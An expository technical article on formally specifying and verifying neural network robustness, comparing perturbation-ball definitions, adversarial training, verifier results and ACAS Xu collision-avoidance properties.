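# Robustness as a logical specification, and the problem of training for it with gradients

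## Background: networks, losses, attacks and proofs

Researchers usually call a neural network robust if small changes to its input do not change its output much. For example, an image classifier that recognises a handwritten 7 should still recognise it after a slight change in the brightness of its pixels. Robustness is an example of a specification, a logical statement about a network's inputs and outputs that is either true or false of a given network. Ordinary training fits a network to examples but does not guarantee that it meets any particular specification. Several research groups have therefore tried to train for specifications directly, by turning a formula into a number that training can reduce. This work combines machine learning with formal verification, the branch of computer science that deals with proving that programs do what they should.

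### Networks and training

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes a network as a graph of simple operations that together compute a function f from ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ, that is, from lists of n real numbers to lists of m real numbers. His smallest example takes a number x, computes 2x + 1, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative:

f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1)

The first operation is affine, meaning that it multiplies by constants and adds constants. The second is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Practical networks stack many such operations in layers. A classifier has one output for each class and predicts the class with the largest output. A last step, softmax, often rescales the outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. A classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, is thus a function from ℝ⁷⁸⁴ to ℝ¹⁰.

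The constants in the affine operations are the network's weights, and training means choosing them. The task loss measures how far the network's output f(x) is from the desired output y. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which for a single correct class is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to that class. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over the data.

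A network with two inputs illustrates one such step. Let f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1), and let an output of 0.5 or more mean "yes". At the data point (0.5, 0.4), where the desired output is 1, the network returns 0.8, so the squared error is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The derivative of this loss with respect to the first weight is 2 × (0.8 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.2, so increasing the weight would lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises from 2 to 2.02. Updating the other two constants in the same way brings the output to about 0.86 and the loss to about 0.02.

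### Attacks

A network can have a low loss on the data and still misclassify inputs near the data. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a chapter in the tutorial for the specification language Vehicle, gives the example of an MNIST image that a network confidently classifies as 0. A human would still read the perturbed image as a 0, but the network classifies it as a 5. The tutorial credits Christian Szegedy and his co-authors with first showing, in 2013, that accurate networks fail in this way.

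The perturbation ball of radius ε around an input x̂ sets how far the input may move. It is the set of all inputs x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, where ‖·‖ is some measure of distance. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), compares the usual measures. The L₂ norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the L₁ norm is the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any one coordinate. Verification work mostly uses L∞, under which the ball is a box, so each coordinate has its own constant lower and upper bound. For the point (0.5, 0.4) and ε = 0.1, the box contains every point with x₁ from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0.3 to 0.5. If the network classifies x̂ correctly but misclassifies another input in the ball, that other input is an adversarial example. Meng and colleagues point out that when ε is negligible,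 the absence of adversarial examples is little evidence of real robustness, and when ε is very large, the ball may contain inputs that should be classified differently from x̂.

An attack is a procedure that searches the ball for adversarial examples. The fast gradient sign method takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, leaving the weights alone, and moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α instead:

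x ← proj(x + α · sign(∇ₓL))

Here sign takes the sign of each component of the gradient, and proj maps a point outside the ball to the nearest point in it. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, it performs gradient ascent on the loss.

In the two-input network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at (0.5, 0.4) is 2 × (0.8 − 1) × (2, −3) = (−0.4) × (2, −3) = (−0.8, 1.2). The first component is negative and the second is positive, so PGD lowers x₁ and raises x₂. With α = 0.06 and ε = 0.1, two steps go as follows.

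| Stage | Input | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.40) | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| After the first step | (0.44, 0.46) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After the second step, outside the box | (0.38, 0.52) | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| After projection back into the box | (0.40, 0.50) | 0.3 | 0.49 |

The final output is below 0.5, which now means a classification of "no", so the attack has found an adversarial example. In a network this small, it is also the worst point in the box. PGD does not guarantee this in general, because the loss of a larger network can have many local peaks and the search may stop at a lower one.

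Adversarial training uses the attack to choose the points on which the network learns. Casadio, Daggitt and colleagues (2021), in *Property-driven Training*, write its objective as the ordinary loss with a maximum over the ball in front. Together with the choice of weights w this gives

minimise over w: the average over data points (x̂, y) of max { L(f(x), y) : ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε }

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and gradient descent then adjusts the weights using the loss at the point PGD found instead of at the original data point. In the example, that point is (0.4, 0.5), where the loss is 0.49. One step with learning rate 0.1 changes the function inside the ReLU to 2.056x₁ − 2.93x₂ + 1.14. The output at the bad point rises from 0.3 to 0.497, which is still marginally a "no", so training would have to continue. Adversarial training can lower accuracy on ordinary data. Casadio and colleagues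 trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing images in the MNIST format, and on German traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered test accuracy from 88.2% to 85.1% on the clothing and from 92.4% to 83.5% on the signs.

### Formulas and verifiers

Attacks can only refute robustness. A proof that no adversarial example exists has to cover every point of the ball, and for this the requirement must be a precise formula. Six logical symbols suffice. "A ∧ B" means that A and B are both true; "A ∨ B" means that at least one of them is; "¬A" means that A is false. "A ⇒ B" reads "if A then B", and it fails only when A is true and B is false, so it holds automatically wherever A is false. "∀x" means "for all x" and "∃x" means "there exists an x". Most specifications for networks have the form

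∀x. P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

where the input condition P picks out a set of inputs and the output condition Q says what the network must do on them. For robustness, P(x) says that x lies in the perturbation ball, and Q can say that the correct class has the highest score. The formula is false exactly when its negation, ∃x. P(x) ∧ ¬Q(f(x)), is true. An x that makes the negation true is a counterexample.

Albarghouthi explains why researchers verify partial requirements of this kind. Nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, so there is no complete definition of correctness to check a network against. One can still require that its answer be stable, or that a robot stay below a certain speed.

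A verifier is a program that tries to decide whether a network satisfies a specification. For the two-input network with ε = 0.05, arithmetic on bounds is enough to prove that the output is at least 0.5 throughout the box. x₁ is at least 0.45 and x₂ is at most 0.45, so 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 is at least 0.9 − 1.35 + 1 = 0.55. For general ε, the smallest output is 0.8 − 5ε (until it reaches zero), so the property holds for every radius up to 0.06 and fails beyond it.

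Many verifiers work by looking for a counterexample. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, give the example of a network that steers a car in a cross-wind. It receives the current and the previous position reading, x and y, and must satisfy

∀x, y. (|x| ≤ 3.25 ∧ |y| ≤ 3.25) ⇒ |f(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

A violation is a pair of readings within range for which f(x, y) + 2x − y is either at least 1.25 or at most −1.25. Daggitt and colleagues' tool, Vehicle, turns this "or" into two queries for a verifier named Marabou. If neither query has a solution, the original "for all" statement is true. The tutorial's MNIST run similarly takes nine queries per image, one for each wrong digit whose score might reach that of the right one. Both sample images pass at ε = 0.005.

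The ReLUs make this difficult. Each can be on or off, and the network reduces to an affine function only once that pattern is fixed. Thirty ReLUs allow up to 2³⁰ patterns, about a billion, and a hundred allow about 10³⁰. Verifiers avoid checking every pattern where they can, but Casadio and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only moderately with network size. In *Property-driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow (2025) sorts the available tools into three families. Two encode the network as constraints for a general solver, either a logical solver (SMT) or one for mixed-integer linear programming. The third, abstract interpretation, pushes whole sets of inputs through the network, much as the calculation with bounds did above.

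Pushing bounds through a network is fast but can lose information. Suppose two neurons both carry the value x, between 0 and 1, and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, yet bounds that treat the neurons separately allow anything from −1 to 1. A verifier that uses such bounds may fail to prove a true statement. Meng and colleagues call a proof method sound if everything it proves is true and complete if it can prove everything that is true. They also warn that a counterexample found in a simplified model of the network may not hold for the real network, so it has to be checked. Vehicle's documentation describes Marabou as sound and complete, and another tool, ERAN, as incomplete. NNV's *Image Classification*, a tutorial for a verifier based on abstract interpretation, accordingly lists three possible results: robust, not robust and unknown.

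Completeness does not help if the verifier runs out of time. In *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (2022), the MNIST networks were small by the standards of the time, but Marabou still failed to answer 35% of the queries about ensembles of five networks within 24 hours, compared with roughly 1% of the queries about pairs.

### Sampling, attacking and proving

Casadio and colleagues define three measures of how far a network meets a specification, each based on a different way of checking it. Constraint accuracy is the share of randomly sampled inputs on which the output condition holds. Constraint security is the share of data points around which an attack finds no violation. Verified satisfaction, which they call constraint satisfaction, is the share of data points around which a verifier proves that there is none. A sound proof rules out every successful attack, so verified satisfaction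 cannot exceed constraint security on the same data points. The gap between the two consists of points where the attack missed a violation and points where the verifier could not finish a proof.

Constraint accuracy can make a network look far more robust than either. In the two-input network with ε = 0.1, only one twelfth of the box gives an output below 0.5, so random sampling would report about 92%, although PGD breaks the property in two steps and a verifier would refute it. The gap widens with more inputs. If a score adds up 784 pixels with equal weights, an attacker can push every pixel in the harmful direction at once, whereas the effects of random changes mostly cancel. The worst change in the score is nearly fifty times the typical random one. Casadio and colleagues measured constraint accuracy between 98% and 100%, which is consistent with this. Yet for an ordinary Fashion-MNIST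 network with 30 neurons in its first layer, Marabou could verify that the classification was stable at ε = 0.1 around only three of 200 test images (1.5%). The otherwise identical network with 100 neurons in that layer labelled 88.2% of the unperturbed test images correctly.

cleverhans' *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), a blog post on machine-learning security, had already argued that a security guarantee needs verification instead of testing, and must cover the unusual inputs that an attacker would construct. Statistical guarantees about test error usually concern only new inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

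Proving properties of a network, however, does not make it robust. *Property-Driven Training*, a later chapter of the Vehicle tutorial, reports verification results for a small, ordinarily trained Fashion-MNIST network on 500 images at four increasing values of ε. The property held for 413 images (82.6%) at the smallest radius, then for 149 (29.8%), 19 (3.8%) and finally none. The tutorial and the paper by Casadio and colleagues share several authors, and both use very small networks, so these figures are not an estimate for networks in general, but they show how quickly provable robustness can disappear when training does not target it. Casadio and colleagues see little reason to run a computationally demanding verifier on a network that is not robust, and conclude that the property has to be part of the training. Adversarial training is the established way to do this, but it targets only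 one of several competing definitions of robustness.

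## What a perturbation ball requires and what it leaves out

"Robust within ε" doesn't specify which changed inputs count or what must stay the same on them. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019), a paper on proving robustness, defines a robustness property as a pair (I, K), where I is a region of inputs and K is a class. A network satisfies the property if K has the highest score at every point of I. In the form ∀x. P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)), P(x) means that x is in I, and Q(f(x)) means that K has the highest score. The region is nearly always a perturbation ball around a data point, but there are several competing output conditions, and a network can satisfy one and violate another on the same ball.

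### Four output conditions

Casadio and colleagues compare four definitions of robustness in the 2022 version of their paper. Let x̂ be a data point and c its correct class. Each definition places a condition on every x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε.

| Definition | Condition on every x in the ball | Training method that aims at it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness, CR(ε) | c has the highest score | data augmentation |
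| Strong classification robustness, SCR(ε, η) | f(x)_c ≥ η | logical loss |
| Standard robustness, SR(ε, δ) | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ | adversarial training, logical loss |
| Lipschitz robustness, LR(ε, L) | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L‖x − x̂‖ | Lipschitz training, logical loss |

Data augmentation adds perturbed copies of each image to the training set with the original label. Adversarial training cannot be expected to bring the worst loss in the ball down to zero, so Casadio and colleagues interpret it as aiming for an output change of at most δ. Lipschitz training limits how steeply the output can change, for instance by restricting the weight matrices. CR depends on which class scores highest, which changes abruptly, so it gives gradient descent no useful gradient. SCR instead uses the score f(x)_c, which changes gradually.

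CR and SCR refer to the correct class, while SR and LR compare the network's outputs only with each other. A network that returns the same scores for every input satisfies SR with δ = 0 and LR with L = 0, however many images it misclassifies. *A Generalised Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) also define standard robustness this way. The 2021 version of the paper by Casadio and colleagues instead compared f(x) with the desired output y. That builds in correctness but makes LR almost impossible to satisfy, because at x = x̂ the right-hand side is zero and the network would have to return y exactly.

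### Which definitions imply which

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness. If LR(ε, L) holds, then every x in the ball satisfies

‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L‖x − x̂‖ ≤ Lε

which is SR(ε, δ) with δ = Lε. The converse fails, because SR limits the size of the output change but ignores how suddenly it happens. Take the small ReLU network

f(x) = max(0, 100x) − max(0, 100x − 0.1)

around x̂ = 0. Its output climbs from 0 to 0.1 as x goes from 0 to 0.001 and then stays at 0.1, so SR holds with δ = 0.1 on a ball of any radius. LR with L = 10 allows a change of only 0.01 at x = 0.001, and the actual change is ten times that. A steeper ramp would defeat any larger L in the same way.

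Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness when η is above 0.5 and the outputs are softmax probabilities. If f(x)_c ≥ η > 0.5, the other probabilities add up to less than 0.5, so none of them can reach f(x)_c. The implication doesn't hold for a threshold of 0.4. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15, the first class meets the threshold but the second has the highest probability. Classification robustness doesn't imply strong classification robustness either. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the first class has the highest probability but is below 0.52, the threshold that Casadio and colleagues use.

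LR around a single point is weaker than Lipschitz continuity, which limits the output change between every pair of inputs. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of a function that equals x when x is rational and 0 when x is irrational. This function satisfies LR around 0 with L = 1 for every ε, although it is discontinuous at every other point. LR coincides with Lipschitz continuity only when it holds around every input.

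### Where standard and classification robustness disagree

Neither SR nor CR implies the other. Casadio and colleagues show this with two hypothetical MNIST images of a 7. The network gives the first an 85% probability of being a 7 and the second only 51%. The table shows how two possible perturbations would affect each image, using δ = 0.1 for illustration.

| Probability of 7 before | After | Predicted class after | SR | CR |
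|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 83% | 7 | holds | holds |
| 85% | 45% | 9 | fails | fails |
| 51% | 91% | 7 | fails | holds |
| 51% | 49% | 9 | holds | fails |

The definitions agree on the confident image because the correct class has a large lead. Suppose SR holds, with distance measured as the largest change in any one score. Then no score moves by more than δ, so the correct class's lead over its nearest rival shrinks by at most 2δ. If the lead at x̂ is greater than 2δ, the class cannot change anywhere in the ball. For the first image, no rival can have more than 15%, so the lead is at least 0.7 and SR with any δ below 0.35 guarantees CR. For the second image, the lead may be only 0.02, so δ would have to be below 0.01. SCR with η = 0.52 fails at the second image even without a perturbation, because the ball includes x̂ itself.

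Casadio and colleagues regard both disagreements as errors of CR and recommend avoiding CR and SCR. Whether they are right depends on how the rest of the system uses the output. A jump from 51% to 91% caused by noise is a fault if a later component uses the probabilities, but it has no effect if that component uses only the predicted class. In the second case, the slight drop from 51% to 49% is more serious because it changes the decision. The choice matters in practice because Flinkow and colleagues observe that adversarial training improves standard robustness, while most verification work checks classification robustness.

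### Training for one definition and proving another

To see how much the choice matters, Casadio and colleagues trained four networks on Fashion-MNIST and four on a ten-class subset of the German traffic signs (GTSRB). In each group, they trained one network with cross-entropy alone and the other three with an added logical loss for SCR, SR or LR. All the networks had two layers, with 30 neurons in the first and ten outputs. They then used Marabou to try to prove CR, SR and LR around each of 200 test images, with ε = 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10.

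The networks trained for LR did best on standard robustness. Marabou proved SR for 100% of the clothing images and 97% of the traffic signs, but it proved LR, the property these networks were trained for, for almost none. Training for SCR raised the share of images with proven CR, as expected from the implication, but by about a tenth as much as LR training raised the share with proven SR. LR training also raised the share with proven CR more than SCR training did.

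The experiment's settings weaken the paper's conclusion that one should train for the stronger property to verify the weaker one. LR with ε = 0.1 and L = 10 implies SR with δ = 1, but the SR network was trained, and Marabou tested, with δ = 10. The LR network was therefore trained toward a limit ten times tighter than the one it had to meet. An SR network trained with δ = 1 might have done equally well, but the experiment did not include one. The tighter limit may also explain the gain on CR, since a class that leads by more than 2 points stays ahead when no score moves by more than 1.

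The weak result for SCR may be due to the scale of the networks' scores. Marabou could not handle softmax, so the networks returned scores cut off at −100 and 100. On that scale, a class can score 0.52 and still be far below another class, so the proof that SCR implies CR no longer applies.

The 0% for LR is harder to interpret. Attacks broke LR under every training method tested, which suggests real violations, but the paper also describes LR as not yet feasible to verify with solvers such as Marabou. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) ran into Marabou's limits with a drone controller and checked a form of standard robustness instead. Any counterexample to that weaker property also violates LR for the same L, but proving the weaker property doesn't show whether LR holds.

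These are 2022 results on two-layer networks, and Lipschitz methods do not have to rely on such a solver. If LR holds with a known constant L and the correct class leads by m points, the calculation above shows that the class cannot change within a radius of m/(2L). *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) surveys ten years of networks designed to be certifiable, which means a program can return a radius within which the classification is guaranteed, without running an external verifier. The 0% comes from a single combination of training and proof methods, so it is weak evidence about whether LR is attainable.

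### Balls that cross a class boundary

All four definitions share the same input condition, so its weaknesses affect all of them. The most obvious problem is that no network can satisfy CR if two data points of different classes lie no more than 2ε apart, because the point halfway between them belongs to both balls and would need two labels. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and the L∞ norm, this conflict becomes unavoidable at ε = 0.5, because the image whose pixels are all 0.5 lies in the ball around every image. Casadio and colleagues consider it usually safe to assume that training images lie away from class boundaries, but they warn that CR and SCR can become inconsistent when images lie close to a boundary.

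Almost no classifier satisfies CR if it is required around every possible input instead of only around every data point. Two inputs just on either side of a decision boundary are within ε of each other but have different classes. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* concludes that the only exceptions are very artificial functions that leave a strip between the classes where both labels are allowed.

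A ball can also cross a true boundary without containing any other data point. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this by altering MNIST digits within a fixed L∞ distance to try to change which digit people saw. An algorithm made 100 images by moving test images towards training images of other classes, and one author edited another 50 by hand. Forty people labelled samples of these images mixed with ordinary digits. At ε = 0.4, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the algorithm's images and 88% of the hand-edited images.

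The experiment then used a network certified for exactly this radius. Its proof guarantees the original test label throughout the ball for 87% of test images. The network kept the original label on 96% of the algorithm's images. It agreed with the human labellers on 63% of those images and on 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof is correct, but for many of these images it guarantees the wrong label, as judged by the human labellers.

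A radius of 0.4 is close to the absolute limit of 0.5, but Tramèr and colleagues argue that shrinking the ball would not fix the problem, because no radius is right when distance does not match meaning. Let ε* be the distance from x̂ to the nearest image that people would put in another class, and suppose that some image farther away belongs, in people's judgment, to the same class as x̂. A ball with a radius ε below ε* leaves out that harmless image, while a larger ball contains an image whose label should change. A distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would avoid this dilemma, but it would also solve the classification task, since one labelled example per class would be enough to label every other image correctly. In the experiments, even models trained for radii below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these altered digits than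 an undefended network.

Photographs show the same mismatch. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) compares two altered versions of a photograph of a tennis ball. One change is almost invisible and has an L₂ size of 24.3. The other replaces the ball with a strawberry and has an L₂ size of 23.2. Any L₂ perturbation ball around the original photograph that includes the first change also includes the second.

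### Harmless changes outside the ball

Many harmless changes lie far outside any reasonable ball. Suppose a digit has a white stroke one pixel wide on a black background. Moving the digit sideways by one pixel turns some white pixels black, so the L∞ distance is 1, the largest possible. This puts the shifted digit outside every ball with ε below 1, including those with ε = 0.1 in the experiments above. Rotating the digit can have the same effect because it also moves the strokes. Brightening the whole image by 0.2 also takes it outside the ε = 0.1 balls.

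Attackers do not have to stay inside the perturbation ball. Researchers call an adversarial example unrestricted if no norm limits the change and people would still give the image its original label. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that a small norm is sufficient for an altered image to fool the human eye, but not necessary. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) changes colours and textures to produce natural-looking images that are far from the originals in pixel distance. These images fooled both classifiers and captioning systems, and a proof for a pixel ball gives no protection against them.

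Replacing the ball with "every change that preserves the meaning" creates a different problem, because nobody has a formula for that set of changes. Colour attacks, for example, sometimes produce unnatural images, as *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022) notes. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people evaluate such attacks, found that earlier papers often discussed unrestricted examples imprecisely. Its definition still depends on a true label and on whether people notice the change. People can judge those conditions for individual images, but a verifier needs a mathematical description of the whole region. Data augmentation with a known transformation, such as rotation, is easier because training only needs sample images.

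### Sentences and their embeddings

Language poses a different problem, because most points in the ball do not correspond to any sentence. A language classifier first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the ball surrounds that embedding. Sentences are discrete, so their embeddings are isolated points with gaps between them.

In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on two datasets, one of questions asking whether the user is talking to a robot, which a chatbot might have a legal duty to recognise, and one of medical queries. They shortened the embeddings to 30 numbers and trained a small classifier on them. They altered the sentences with typing errors, word changes and, for the medical queries, automatic rewrites, and counted how many altered sentences fell inside the regions to be verified. The figures below are for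 classifiers trained in the ordinary way and verified with ERAN.

| Region around each sentence | Robot questions: regions proved | Robot questions: altered sentences inside | Medical: regions proved | Medical: altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ ball, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| L∞ ball, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around the sentence and altered versions of it | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

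The small balls have a high share of successful proofs, but that share is misleading on its own because the balls contain only ten of the 11,209 altered medical queries. The larger balls contain many more sentences, but ERAN can prove almost nothing about those balls.

The last row uses boxes instead of balls. Each is the smallest box around the embeddings of several altered versions of a sentence, with the coordinates rotated to fit the data more tightly. For the robot questions, these boxes have about the same volume as the larger balls. On the medical queries, ERAN proved ten times as many of the boxes, and adversarial training inside such boxes helped further. With the verifier Marabou, the best results after training were 45.87% for the robot questions and 83.48% for the medical queries. The shape of the region therefore matters as well as its size. However, the comparison somewhat favours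 the boxes, because similar alterations produced both the boxes and the test sentences.

A box can still contain sentences whose meaning differs from the original's. When asked to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", a chatbot produced a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation, not whether they are human. If such a sentence falls inside a verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it.

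### Sensor readings and yes-or-no inputs

Using a single radius also treats a change of ε as equally significant in every coordinate. This is reasonable for pixels, but a controller may receive a speed in metres per second and an angle in radians. With ε = 0.1, the speed may vary by 0.1 metres per second and the angle by almost six degrees. If an engineer expresses the angle in degrees instead, the same ε allows only a tenth of a degree, and the controller might now count as robust even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Rescaling every input to run from 0 to 1 doesn't solve this, because the change allowed in each input then depends on the range chosen to scale it.

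Flinkow and colleagues point out that sensor readings, unlike pixels, have a well-defined physical meaning, so engineers can often set separate limits for each one. The resulting region is still a box, but its sides have different lengths, and it does not have to surround any data point.

Yes-or-no inputs fit a perturbation ball even less well. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the common practice of coding "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1, then letting the input take any value between them during verification. A value such as 0.97 has no meaning, so a counterexample there need not reveal a fault. A ball with ε below 1 contains these values but excludes the only possible change, a switch between yes and no. Restricting the input to exactly 0 or 1 would be correct, but each either-or constraint greatly increases the computation needed for verification.

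### Inputs far from the data

Balls around data points guarantee nothing about other inputs, including most of those the network will receive in use. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) reports that the regions verifiers can verify as robust around reference images are too small to cover images in the test set. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes nearly all existing work as using data points as the specification in this way.

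Geng and colleagues propose instead defining the region as all inputs that switch certain neurons in the network on or off in a pattern typical of a class. On MNIST, they could verify a large part of the input space this way while covering 84% of the data. This region depends on the network rather than on distance from a particular image, so retraining the network also changes the specification used to check it.

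A specification that covered the whole input space would require too much. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that it should cover only the inputs a network will actually encounter, and that there is no reason to require any particular behaviour elsewhere. Most combinations of pixel values look like noise and have no correct class. Researchers usually can't write down the set of realistic inputs, so they approximate it with small regions around the training data. The sentence study shows how little volume realistic inputs can occupy. Its larger balls covered less than one part in 10²² of the box enclosing the dataset of robot questions, yet they contained more than a third of the altered sentences.

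### Why researchers still use the ball

The ball's main advantage is that it replaces a question about meaning with arithmetic. Broadly defined, an adversarial example is any input that an attacker designs to make the network wrong. Tramèr and colleagues, who are among the ball's strongest critics, explain that this definition is hard to work with because it requires a correct label for every input. A ball requires only a labelled data point, a norm and a radius. Someone who knows nothing about clothing or traffic signs can write the specification, and research groups that use the same data points, norm and radius can compare results. The annual competition for neural network verifiers relies on shared benchmarks of this kind.

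A perturbation ball also takes little computation to search. After each PGD step, projecting back into an L∞ ball only requires limiting each coordinate's change to at most ε in either direction. *SCA* (2024), which proposes unrestricted attacks, attributes the popularity of norm-bounded attacks to their simplicity and effectiveness.

Verification benefits even more from boxes. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues compare the computation needed to enclose p points in m dimensions. For a box, it grows in proportion to m, while for the convex hull, the tightest convex shape around the points, it grows like p to the power m/2. All verifiers accept boxes, but most of the leading tools do not support zonotopes, which are more precise and still need little computation.

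For images and small radii, the ball is also a reasonable minimum requirement. Every point in it is a valid image, and if the radius is small enough that people see no difference, a change of class is a fault whatever else the specification leaves out. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the network behaves correctly, especially if the radius was chosen because proofs succeed at that size, as with the smallest balls around sentences. Engineers who know what each input means can give every coordinate its own bounds and keep most of the computational advantages, but this requires the domain knowledge that the ball was meant to make unnecessary.

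## Stating requirements as formulas over inputs and outputs

The perturbation ball is one choice of input condition among many in the general form ∀x. P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)). Written out for an MNIST image x̂ of class c and the L∞ norm, the two conditions for robustness are

P(x): x̂ᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ x̂ᵢ + ε for each of the 784 pixels i

Q(f(x)): f(x)_c > f(x)_k for each of the nine other classes k

Both parts are ordinary inequalities joined by "and". An engineer can change the bounds, add comparisons or join some of them with "or", and the specification will still be true or false of a given network.

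Some requirements do not separate inputs from outputs this neatly. The output condition of Lipschitz robustness, for example, contains x as well as f(x). One remedy is to verify a slightly larger network, g(x) = (x, f(x)), which returns its input alongside the original output. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that uses this method. Its proposers wanted to check that a controller for taxiing aircraft stays close to a linear function of its inputs, so they added connections that carry the inputs straight to the output.

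### Property 2 of the ACAS Xu networks

The oldest benchmark in neural network verification comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises its own aircraft, the ownship, how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, is nearby. Developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of over 2 GB, then explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 MB. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used a new verifier to test ten properties of these networks, none of which involves perturbation balls.

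Seven quantities describe an encounter. Two of them, the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until loss of vertical separation (nine), select one of the 45 networks. The other five are the inputs of the selected network. Property 2 bounds three of these inputs. The last column of the table fills in the missing limits from property 7, which covers a very wide range of encounters.

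| Input | Meaning | Bound in property 2 | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder, in feet | at least 55,947.691 | 55,947.691 to 60,760 |
| θ | direction of the intruder from the ownship, in radians | none | −π to π |
| ψ | heading of the intruder relative to the ownship's, in radians | none | −π to π |
| v_own | speed of the ownship, in feet per second | at least 1145 | 1145 to 1200 |
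| v_int | speed of the intruder, in feet per second | at most 60 | 0 to 60 |

The intruder is at least 17 km away and moves at 18 metres per second or less, while the ownship flies at 349 metres per second or more. These ranges form a box that does not surround any data point. The box includes every angle but takes up only about one five-thousandth of the volume that property 7 covers.

Each network returns five scores, one each for "clear of conflict" (COC), weak left (WL), weak right (WR), strong left (SL) and strong right (SR). The lowest score marks the best action. In this situation "clear of conflict" should never be the worst action, so its score must not be the highest:

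∀ρ, θ, ψ, v_own, v_int. (ρ ≥ 55947.691 ∧ v_own ≥ 1145 ∧ v_int ≤ 60) ⇒ (y_COC < y_WL ∨ y_COC < y_WR ∨ y_COC < y_SL ∨ y_COC < y_SR)

The property holds if at least one comparison is true. For example, it holds if COC scores 4 and the other four actions score 1, 2, 3 and 5, even though the network then advises a weak left turn. Replacing each "∨" with "∧" would make the requirement much stronger, because the network would always have to advise "clear of conflict". An input violates property 2 only if all four comparisons are false, meaning that no other score is higher than COC's.

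Flinkow and colleagues use property 2 as an example and give its three bounds correctly, but when they convert the bounds into a box, they list 60 feet per second as the lower limit on the intruder's speed instead of the upper limit. That box would contain the faster intruders, which the property does not cover, and exclude nearly all the slow ones it applies to. They also mention six inputs but list five, the number in the original paper.

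A precisely written requirement can still be stricter than it needs to be. Katz and colleagues tested property 2 on 36 networks and found violations in 35, but they report that this behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may continue to recommend turning even when the intruder is far away.

Some other ACAS Xu properties have an "or" in their input or output conditions. Property 6 applies when the intruder's direction is between 0.7 and π or between −π and −0.7, so its inputs form two boxes. A verifier can check each box separately, because (A ∨ B) ⇒ Q is equivalent to (A ⇒ Q) ∧ (B ⇒ Q). Property 8 allows the network either to repeat "weak left" or to advise "clear of conflict", so its output condition joins two groups of four comparisons with an "or". Flinkow and colleagues expect such conditions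 to be common for controllers, because engineers want to rule out unsafe actions without dictating which safe action to take.

### Groups of classes and impossible answers

Cordeiro and colleagues divide specifications into three families. Geometric properties, such as robustness in a ball, depend only on the positions of data points. Domain-specific properties, such as those of ACAS Xu, depend on what the inputs and outputs mean. Hyperproperties require guarantees for any input, including inputs far from the data. The families can overlap, since a specification can combine a ball with a condition that depends on what the outputs mean.

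Fashion-MNIST provides an example. Six of its classes are clothing (T-shirt, trouser, pullover, dress, coat and shirt) and three are footwear (sandal, sneaker and ankle boot). Mistaking a sneaker for a boot is less serious than mistaking it for a coat. For an image x̂ of footwear, one could therefore require the footwear classes to have more probability in total:

∀x. ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ (sum of f(x)_j over footwear) > (sum of f(x)_k over clothing)

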